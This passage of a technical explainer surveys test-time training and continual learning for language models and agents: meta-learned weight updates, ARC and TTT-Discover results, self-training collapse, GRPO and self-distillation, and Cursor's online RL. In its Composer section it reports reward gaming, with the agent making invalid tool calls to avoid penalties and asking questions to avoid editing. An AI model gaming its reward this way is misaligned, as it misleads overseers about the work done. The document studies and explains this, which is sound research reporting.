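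*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses its weights to carry some of the information lost when text leaves its sliding attention window. The window holds about 8,000 tokens, and the model takes one gradient step for roughly every 1,000 tokens. The steps change only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also contains a second MLP that stays fixed during use, to protect what the model learned in its original training. The number of updated blocks matters because the changing weights are the only storage for text outside the window. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three blocks was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve did little better.

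Ordinary training looks for weights that work well as they are. This model needs starting weights $W_0$ that work well *after* a series of updates, so Tandon and colleagues train it on that directly. For each training text, they run the whole test-time loop, add up the losses along the way, and adjust the starting weights to make the total smaller:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

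Every $W_{i-1}$ in the sum depends on $W_0$ through the earlier updates, so training has to compute gradients of gradients. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. One toy experiment used a Transformer without attention, which has no memory of earlier tokens. Test-time updates barely helped this model after ordinary training, but after meta-learning they brought it almost level with a Transformer that has full attention.

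Tandon and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion weights and tested them on books. Their method's loss stayed below that of full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which compress the past into a fixed-size state, fell behind as texts got longer. At 128,000 tokens, their model also processed its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But training on texts of 8,000 tokens, about the length developers use for most training, took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

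Most of the advantage over full attention comes from the early part of the text and is already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so the lower loss does not measure what the model learned from the book. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights are better for the opening because they don't also have to be good for the rest of the book. A cleaner test compares the same model with its updates on and off. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) did this in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, using eleven long streams of human-written text. The updates helped slightly, lowering the average loss by 0.034 nats, which means that the model gave the right next token about 3% more probability.

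It also doesn't extend to exact details. In one test, Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a long text and asked the models to repeat it.

| Length of text (tokens) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sliding window, no updates | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| End-to-End Test-Time Training | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
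| Share of the text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The last row is the calculated share of cases in which the key falls inside the window. Both models find the key about that often, so the updates don't help. An agent that needs an order number from the start of a long log would have to search for it or keep a note.

### In-place TTT

End-to-End Test-Time Training changes how developers train a model from the beginning. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, designed a method for models that already exist. It keeps the model's attention as it is and adds no new layers. An MLP in a current model has two matrices that turn the input into a set of internal activations, and a third, the down-projection, that turns those activations into the output. Only the third changes. For each chunk, the model first uses the current matrix to produce its output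 and then updates it:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\,V_i^{\top} Z_i$$

$Z_i$ holds the activations for the tokens in chunk $i$. $V_i$ holds a target for each token, which a small trained component builds from the tokens that follow it. Suppose a document gives Dana's phone extension near the start. The update links the activations for "Dana's extension is" with the number that came next, so when the phrase appears again, the layer pushes the output towards that number. Feng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the update raises the score of the right token and leaves other tokens' scores almost unchanged. Under the same assumptions, they prove that using the current token as its own target, as earlier methods did, gives almost no benefit.

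The added term doesn't depend on the current value of $W$, so the system can compute the terms for many chunks at once and then add them up. This makes the method fast, but the steps no longer get smaller as the error shrinks, as they did in the one-weight example. A passage that appears ten times with the same activations adds the same amount ten times, even if the model had learned it after the first.

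The method requires further training before use. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 35 billion more tokens before testing it. Their comparison model had the same further training without the updates. On RULER, a set of tests on long texts, the updates raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000 tokens and lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4,000. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. Of two follow-up papers, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the target, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates selective, depending on the query.

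### Training on a task's few examples

Some problems come with a few worked examples, which make better training material than plain text. *Continual-ARC*, for example, uses ARC puzzles, each of which has two to seven example pairs of grids in the standard version.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned each puzzle into a small training set. If a puzzle had four example pairs, they hid the answer to one and trained the model to produce it from the other three, then repeated this for each pair. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids produced up to 250 exercises per puzzle. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle. The model then solved several transformed copies of the real question, and the system chose an answer by vote.

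A Llama model with 8 billion weights solved 18.3% of 400 public puzzles before its weights were updated for each puzzle, and 47.1% after. It had already trained on thousands of artificial puzzles in the same format. In experiments with a smaller model on 80 puzzles, the full method solved 29. It solved 16 fewer without the flips and rotations, 11 fewer when it trained on isolated pairs with no other examples to compare, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter.

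The improvement was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks in ordinary language. Accuracy was 50.5% with ten examples in the context and 57.8% with training on the same ten. Training helped most on tasks with a regular pattern, such as matching brackets. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on a task that involves evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps of calculation.

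The method has outlasted those models. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit test-time training for the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions. The 2025 winner solved 24% of a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Entrants have small budgets, which favours small models with special training. Large commercial models have since scored well above them without such training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a March 2026 survey, lists a combination of several models at 72.9%.

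### Reinforcement learning on one target problem

A model can train on a problem that has no worked examples if a program can score its attempted solutions. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to search for record-breaking solutions to open problems. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the model's own attempts at one problem.

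The system keeps a store of earlier solutions. At each step, it picks eight starting points from the store and has the model make 64 attempts to improve on each. It scores all 512 results, adds them to the store and updates an adapter. After 50 steps, it returns the best solution it has found. It picks starting points based on the best result each has led to, rather than the average, and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

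Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward. Here only the best attempt matters, and nobody will use the model afterwards. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt $a$ with reward $R(a)$ the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R} \text{ over attempts from the same starting point}}$$

Training makes attempts with weights above 1 more likely and the rest less likely, while a separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. If three attempts earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their rewards minus the average are −1, 0 and +1, so ordinary training would neither encourage nor discourage the middle attempt. With $\beta = 2$, their weights minus 1 are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training discourages the middle attempt too. The system adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because too high a value makes early training unstable and too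 low a value makes late improvements count for almost nothing.

The table compares TTT-Discover with earlier records and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training, as many as TTT-Discover makes.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős minimum overlap, a bound in number theory (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
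| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program for an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1371 | none | 5390 | 1161 |
| AtCoder programming contest on fishing nets (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

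Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including those where they set no record. These include the second inequality, packing circles into a square, where they only equalled the best known results, and another chip-programming contest, where they didn't beat the best human entry. On the cell data, OpenEvolve, a search method that doesn't change the weights, scored 0.70 with the same number of attempts, so training added very little there.

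Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched off parts of the method to test how much training contributed to the result on the matrix program. Independent attempts, with neither training nor reuse of earlier solutions, reached a running time of 5,352 microseconds. Training alone hardly helped, at 5,274. Reuse alone reached 2,061, and the full method reached 1,203. The reward weighting was also essential, because reuse combined with ordinary average-reward training reached only 1,986. On this problem, reuse helped more than training, and training was useful only in combination with reuse. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large enough that luck is unlikely to explain the pattern.

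A run costs about $500. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. If every attempt fails a pass-or-fail test, they all get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) cuts the cost of training by updating only a small model that proposes high-level changes, while a larger model writes the full solutions.

### When an agent trains on its own failures

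An agent doing a long task produces a lot of text it could train on as it works, but some of that text records its mistakes. Suppose Dana's assistant keeps running a test command that can't work. If the harness trains the model on its recent actions, the model becomes more likely to run the command again. That produces more of the same text, and the next update makes the command more likely still.

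Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, call this the repeated self-training loop. They studied it on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with a 50-step limit. Every five steps, their system trained an adapter on the latest text and then let the agent continue with the new adapter. The training text kept including new material in successful runs, but in failed runs it became repetitive early and stayed that way.

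Their remedy, Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT), gives repeated text less influence. For each token $j$ in the new training text, the system looks at the three-token sequences that contain it and counts how often the most common of them has already appeared in the run's training text. If that count is $f_j$, the token's loss gets the weight

$$w_j = \max\left(0.05,\ \frac{1}{1+f_j}\right)$$

New tokens have full weight, and a phrase that has already appeared three times has a quarter of that weight. If the assistant repeats a bad command but gets a new error message, the command hardly affects the update, but the error message counts in full. A simpler filter that skipped repetitive updates altogether would lose the error message too.

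With Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate on ALFWorld was 50.7% without training, 53.1% with unfiltered training and 55.7% with aTTT. The evidence that aTTT beats no training is fairly good. The 5-point difference is about three times its standard error, and training on either of two other kinds of text, the environment's replies or a summary of progress, also raised the success rate by at least 3.6 points. The evidence that the weighting itself helps is weaker, because the 2.6-point gain over unfiltered training is about one standard error. On SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix real software bugs, aTTT raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8% to 62.7%.

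Wang and colleagues think that aTTT mostly keeps a capable agent on track and teaches it little new. This fits their finding that Qwen3.5-4B, which solved only 1.9% of the household tasks without training, never got above 5.5% with any version. They also tried putting the progress summaries into the context instead of training on them. This gave 49.3%, against 54.3% for aTTT with the same summaries, so training the adapter had a benefit that the text alone did not.

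Those runs last at most 50 steps on ALFWorld. Luo and colleagues ran the loop for much longer. Their models wrote 105 chunks of text in a row, more than 100,000 tokens, and trained on each chunk before writing the next. The researchers periodically measured the models' loss on passages written by people. Compared with the same models with the updates discarded, the loss was 3.01 nats higher in the smallest model, 6.00 in a medium one and 0.40 in the largest, which has 3 billion weights. A rise of 3 nats means that the right token gets about a twentieth of its former probability. By the end, almost all the smallest model's text was repetition. Tandon and colleagues had earlier found no problem when their model trained on its own writing, but they stopped after 8,000 tokens.

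The damage builds up because each update changes the text that the next one trains on. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the text and a second copy trained on it, more than 98% of the damage disappeared, so the fact that a model wrote the text isn't the main cause. The damage also doesn't depend on the End-to-End design. Qwen3-4B, which was trained in the ordinary way, got worse by 1.23 nats in the same kind of loop, though the same updates helped when people had written the text.

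Luo and colleagues compared several remedies. Giving repeated text less weight, the idea behind aTTT, left 54% of the damage. Restoring the weights every eight chunks left only 6%, but also lost more than half of the benefit of training on human text. Mixing in human text worked well if it came often. Replacing 33 of the 105 chunks with human text at even intervals left 6% of the damage, while replacing 33 in bursts left about 60%.

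The proposed remedy, Settlement, applies each update to a temporary copy of the weights and keeps it only if the loss on a separate passage of human text doesn't rise. This removed nearly all the damage, mostly by rejecting updates. On self-written text, it accepted only 22 of 936 updates in the smallest model, which is close to not training at all. On human text, it accepted 89 of 113 and kept a useful improvement.

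For agents, the check can use task reward instead of text. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents bought exactly the right product 16.0% of the time without updates, 10.5% when they kept every update, and 18.5% with Settlement, which kept 10 of 180 updates. On ALFWorld, two out of three runs that kept every update ended up completing none of 134 new tasks, while runs with Settlement completed 88% to 94%. Builders who want an agent to train on its own actions should set aside some independent tasks for checking updates and be ready to reject most of the updates.

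It may also be better not to train at all on some tasks. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026), a separate system despite the similar name, trains a model to decide when to use test-time training and which method to use. Lu and Kankanhalli point out that a badly chosen method can waste computation or make the model worse.

### Effects on an evaluation

An evaluator needs to know when the system restores its weights. If it does so after every item, the items stay independent and an ordinary average is valid. However, the system then has no gain over a stateless baseline, however high it scores, because nothing it learns carries over to the next item. TTT-Discover, for example, can set a record on one problem and start the next from its original weights. If the weights carry over, the score on item 50 depends on the previous 49, so the evaluator needs fixed task orders and a comparison run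 with the weights reset, as for any other agent with persistent state.

Published methods restore the weights at different points. aTTT restores them after each run of a task, and In-place TTT after each document. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) returns to the same base model for every ARC puzzle. Mistakes in restoring the weights are easy to make and hard to see in an average score. One check is to run an item in a fresh process, then run it again with the same random seed after fifty other items. The answers should match, apart from small numerical differences.

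Tandon and colleagues record the loss on each chunk of an input before the model trains on it, so their figures are comparable with those of a fixed model. A loss measured after the update would mostly reflect memorisation.

Some methods train on more than one test item at a time. TTRL, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues contrast with their own method, trains on a whole test set without its labels. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. The resulting score may be accurate, but only for a system that has all the questions before it has to answer any, whereas Dana's assistant gets its tickets one at a time. The same issue is less obvious in the work of Akyürek and colleagues, where a single adapter trained on the examples from all the BIG-Bench Hard tasks did better than separate adapters. They acknowledge that this amounts to training on the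 whole dataset at once. An evaluator can test whether such a method would help in deployment by letting it train on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

A method that trains against a scoring program can learn to exploit that program. Yuksekgonul and colleagues guarded against this where they could. For the cell data, they trained on one dataset and reported results on two others. For the programming contests, they trained on tests they had generated and submitted the best program to the official site. The mathematical bounds don't need such a precaution because anyone can check the solution directly.

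The untrained attempts in the TTT-Discover table help show how much the extra computation would have improved results without any training. On the Erdős problem, those attempts alone beat the earlier AI record and account for over a third of TTT-Discover's improvement on that record. This comparison matches only the number of attempts and leaves out the computation used for training. Total running time or money spent is a better basis for comparison, and both vary widely. Franzen and colleagues need 12 to 51 seconds per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and Akyürek and colleagues need about seven minutes on a data-centre chip. The 2025 ARC winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, while Chollet and colleagues list a commercial model with a special harness at 54% for $31.

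Reported running times can leave out some of the compute a method uses. The running time for In-place TTT excludes its 35 billion tokens of preparation. With aTTT, 140 household tasks took 28.3 minutes instead of 14.6, not counting the work done by the separate chips that handled training. The agent without aTTT could have attempted nearly every task twice in that time, so where the environment reports success or failure, it would be fairer to compare aTTT with an agent that gets two attempts.

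## Updating weights from a stream of tasks

Test-time training normally discards its weight updates after each input. A developer can instead keep them, so that the model retains what it learned from earlier tasks. Training then continues for as long as the service runs, and the developer has to keep deciding whether to replace the weights in use with the latest ones.

Each cycle starts with the service recording the agent's attempts at real tasks. The outcome of an attempt, such as a failed test or an annoyed reply, supplies a reward or a correction. A training program uses this feedback to update an adapter or the whole model. The developer then compares the new version with the one in use and deploys it only if it is better. Once deployed, it produces the data for the next cycle. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of this kind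 for code completion. The system's developers release a new model only if users accept more of its suggestions in an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and some the new.

The feedback may be only a yes or no, such as a customer saying whether a problem is solved. Sometimes the agent later receives the right answer, for example from an expert review. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests both kinds of feedback on agents with frozen weights. When the weights can change, GRPO needs only the yes or no, while self-distillation can also use the text of a correction.

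### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose Dana's assistant makes four attempts at a bug, and only the first and last pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

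PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. The second model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by using the group's average reward instead. To keep updates small, GRPO limits how far one batch can move a token's probability and penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy.

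All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so if an attempt has nine good steps and one bad one, training discourages all ten. If all four attempts fail, or all four pass, every advantage is zero.

The bigger problem for deployed agents is the need for repeated attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each maths question, but an assistant can't send a customer four different replies to see which works best. Simulated tasks can be repeated, so GRPO got 32 attempts at each one when *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* compared weight updates with context methods.

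### Self-distillation

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, present a method that can learn from a single attempt if the environment explains what went wrong. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message. The system then puts the feedback in the context and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer. It doesn't write a new one. With the feedback in view the model acts as the teacher, and without it as the student. Each token $y_t$ gets its own advantage:

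$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. In one example, a user asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model's answer included $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The feedback changed the probabilities mainly where the code sets the end of the range. If the faulty token's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.1, its advantage would be −2.1, while a token that stayed at 0.9 would have an advantage of zero. Training therefore corrects the mistake and barely changes the rest of the answer.

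On 131 programming-contest questions, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model was trained and scored on the same questions, so these figures don't show how well the learning transfers to new problems, although half of the program tests were hidden during training. On science and tool-use tasks with separate test questions, SDPO's lead was smaller, at 70.2% to 66.6%.

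The contest result also depends on successful attempts, which the teacher could see when other attempts failed. In a shorter experiment, SDPO scored 48.3% with both error messages and successful attempts, but 39.9% with error messages alone. An agent that fails at its only live attempt has just the error message. Better feedback may make up some of the difference. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning beat showing it a reference solution by 5.27 points.

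SDPO is limited by how well the model can use feedback in its context. It beat GRPO only slightly with small models, and did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The teacher also changes as the model trains, which can make training unstable. When the teacher used the model's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached about 50% when the teacher's weights followed the model's slowly.

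Ordinary user messages can also serve as feedback. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations between people and older chatbots, selected because the users had complained or asked for corrections. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on unselected conversations raised the win rate only to 50.7% and lowered the score on hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. Irrelevant messages do little harm. For example, if a user gets a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email.

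### Cursor's Tab and Composer models

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, has trained two models on its users' behaviour. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains a simple version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

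$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of success. The actual reward also depends on the size of the edit and any suggestions that might follow.

The calculation of each update assumes that the data came from the model being updated, so after every step Cursor has to release the new checkpoint (the saved weights) to users and collect new data before it can take the next step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, when Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. GitHub also used reinforcement learning for a similar model in Copilot, but updated it in a handful of major releases.

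The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers who worked as before would have accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was having fewer bad ones to ignore.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training of Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Each training cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and checks the result on several test suites, including Cursor's own CursorBench. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

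In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and Cursor published them without error ranges. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so a count of bugs found later would be more independent evidence.

User behaviour is a noisy reward, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Someone might delete good code because the plan changed, or accept a faulty edit without reading it. The noise also makes small improvements hard to confirm. Suppose a new version raises the acceptance rate from 25% to 25.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an A/B test needs about 118,000 suggestions from each version. Tab could collect them within minutes, but a company whose staff see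 500 suggestions a day would need more than a year.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other case was harder to notice. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a question. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never made it worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop because it monitored the editing rate separately, and then changed the reward. Tab's reward has a similar safe option, since showing nothing scores zero, but Tab's designers wanted the model to use it.

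Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That seems right for an agent that stops editing, but less convincing for faults users can't see. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward misleading or evasive answers.

### CLaaS

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that outside developers can use like an ordinary chat model. A developer changes one line in the harness to send requests to the CLaaS server. The server stores each attempt and its reward in a replay buffer, a pool of recent experience from which a separate process draws training batches. The server loads the updated LoRA adapter into the running model without stopping the service.

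Fallah and colleagues ruled out GRPO because each live task happens only once. They tested SDPO, PPO and REINFORCE++, a simpler method that learns from numerical rewards without a second model. Qwen3-8B had to obey a system prompt with several complex rules while another model, which adapted as Qwen improved, tried to get it to break them. They used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and averaged each result over nine runs.

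| Method | Success on groups not yet seen (%) | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all groups (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| In-context learning | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

Forgetting is the average drop from a group's best score, measured after training on that group, to its final score. In-context learning, which put examples from earlier scenarios in the prompt, had a slightly lower final score than the model with no adaptation. All three kinds of weight update scored much higher. Weight updates also scored higher on unseen groups, which is better evidence of learning because the final scores include scenarios the models had trained on.

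This is strong evidence, but only for one small model on one task. SDPO may have beaten the other training methods partly because it received text feedback, while they received only a number. The in-context version had no system for writing and selecting notes, so the result doesn't show that weight updates would beat a good memory system. The experiment also didn't measure whether Qwen got worse at unrelated work.

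Reusing old attempts helps when data are scarce. With REINFORCE++, success improved as attempts were kept in the buffer longer, up to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50 because the model had changed too much since producing them. Training with SDPO did not collapse at 50 updates.

Changes to the harness can make training data stale too. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes a research system that adds a rule to the agent's prompt after a failure and trains an adapter when the user is away. MetaClaw doesn't train on attempts made before the latest rule, since doing so would penalise mistakes the rule has already fixed.

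### Limiting forgetting

Training a model on its own attempts seems to cause less forgetting than training it on examples written by others. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on expert examples, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. The model kept all three skills when they used self-distillation, in which the teacher is given an expert example and the student isn't. They think this is because the teacher's answers stay closer to what the model would have written on its own.

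Self-distillation doesn't fully prevent forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues tested their contest-trained models on four unrelated measures. The original model averaged 43.5, compared with 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. Most of SDPO's loss was in creative writing, which fell from 13.7 to 11.1.

Another approach is replay, in which the model keeps training on old material as it learns new material. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to replay grows as the model learns more, so they limit which weights can change instead. *Transformer* describes a similar arrangement in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little.

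The model has 1.3 billion weights, and a memory layer replaces the MLP in one of its 22 blocks. The layer is a table of a million slots. For each token, the model runs four parallel lookups, each of which finds the 32 best-matching slots, and combines their contents. Many tokens use some of the same slots, for instance for grammar, so training every slot looked up for a new fact would still damage old knowledge.

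The system therefore looks for slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It scores slot $i$ as

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times the current batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches (1,000 batches of general training text), and $n_i$ is how many of those use it. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the current lookups but appears in all 1,000 background batches. The logarithm is zero, so its score is zero. A slot with 1% of the lookups that appears in only nine background batches scores 0.046. The system trains the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them when learning single facts, and freezes everything else.

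Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Its score fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% after training a LoRA adapter, and by 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which learned at least as many of the new facts as the other methods. The LoRA result suggests that a model may be unable to use much of its old knowledge while an adapter is attached.

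Most current models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models after their original training and also finds little forgetting, whereas mathematical reasoning got much worse when all the weights were trained. Both studies tested mainly factual questions. It is still unclear whether so few slots can hold a skill, such as diagnosing faults in a particular codebase.

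### Shared or separate weights

If users share one set of weights, each can benefit from what the others teach it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a personal assistant on both scores and written hints that a judge model extracted from users' replies. Three simulated users had different preferences: a student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. A shared model took 10.3 sessions on average to satisfy them, while separate models took 15.0. The memory system Mem0 took about 15 in both setups, so in this experiment training took fewer sessions than memory only when the users shared a model.

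The three users never asked for the same thing, though, so the model could tell from the request whose preferences applied. It couldn't do that if two customers both asked for a bug report but wanted different lengths.

Separate adapters solve this and can follow a user's changing tastes. *WASP* (2026) gives each user a LoRA adapter and updates it as new interactions arrive, using resources that don't grow with the user's history. But each adapter learns from only one person's data, and total storage grows with the number of users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) used a private adapter with 4.19 million weights as a comparison. At two bytes per weight, a million such adapters would take up over 8 terabytes.

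They also found that much of what these adapters contain is common across users. A small set of patterns learned from some users' adapters, using 0.8% of the available dimensions, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Their design, LINEUP, keeps a shared bank of adjustments, selects from it using the person's history and current request, and trains only eight numbers per user. It beat private adapters on all six tasks they tried. A compromise is to share weights within an organisation, which Cursor is exploring for Composer.

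Sharing weights between users makes privacy harder to protect. Training on Dana's code could let the model reproduce parts of it for another customer, and deleting the transcripts wouldn't remove their effect on the weights. Deleting a private adapter would remove that effect, as long as nothing else had trained on the same data. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for users' consent and clear rules on the use of their conversations. They also warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over many interactions. If the weights are shared, that behaviour can affect everyone rather than only the user who caused it.

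### Evaluating a model that keeps changing

In the update rule from *Continual Learning Exam*, training replaces $\theta_n$ with $\theta_{n+1}$, which is a new model even if the product's name stays the same. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a benchmark that takes a day to run could test four or five different models and average their scores. The evaluator needs to fix one checkpoint for the whole run and publish its identifier and date with the result. Cursor's A/B figures, for example, were measured on a version of Composer 1.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the later Composer 2.5, which builds on the open model Kimi K2.5 and needs its own tests.

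The evaluator also has to keep test requests out of the training data. If the service trains on all its traffic, running a benchmark once can raise the score on the next run.

A service that gives each of its 10,000 users a private adapter has 10,000 models to test, so the evaluator has to sample users and report the spread of results, including the worst. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) uses one adapter trained on all users as the baseline that a useful personal method should beat. Running each user's tasks with another user's adapter also helps. If that works equally well, the adapter has learned the task and not the person. Safety tests also need to cover a sample of users' adapters, because a base model that passes on its own may fail once an adapter is attached.

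## Compressing context during a long task

Most deployed agents keep the same weights throughout a task. When a long task fills the context window, the harness has to shorten the history so that the agent can continue.

An agent's context window can fill within a few turns. In *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, an agent reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, takes notes and writes a comparison. Its context reached 335,279 tokens in five turns, and 96% of those tokens were file contents. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose million-token window let it finish. With a 200,000-token window, it would have had to stop at the fourth turn. Even when the window is large enough, each turn gets slower and more expensive as the context grows, and models recall details less reliably.

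### The procedure

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how its software kit for developers compacts the history:

1. After each response, the harness adds up the tokens in the context, including the new response.
2. If the total has passed a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the harness adds a message asking the model for a summary.
3. The model writes the summary under headings that the message specifies: the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps, and context to preserve.
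4. The harness deletes the history and puts the summary in its place.
5. The agent continues from the summary.

In Anthropic's example, nearly 100,000 tokens of file analysis shrink to between 2,000 and 3,000. The harness has to start compressing before the window is full, because the model must read the history again to summarise it.

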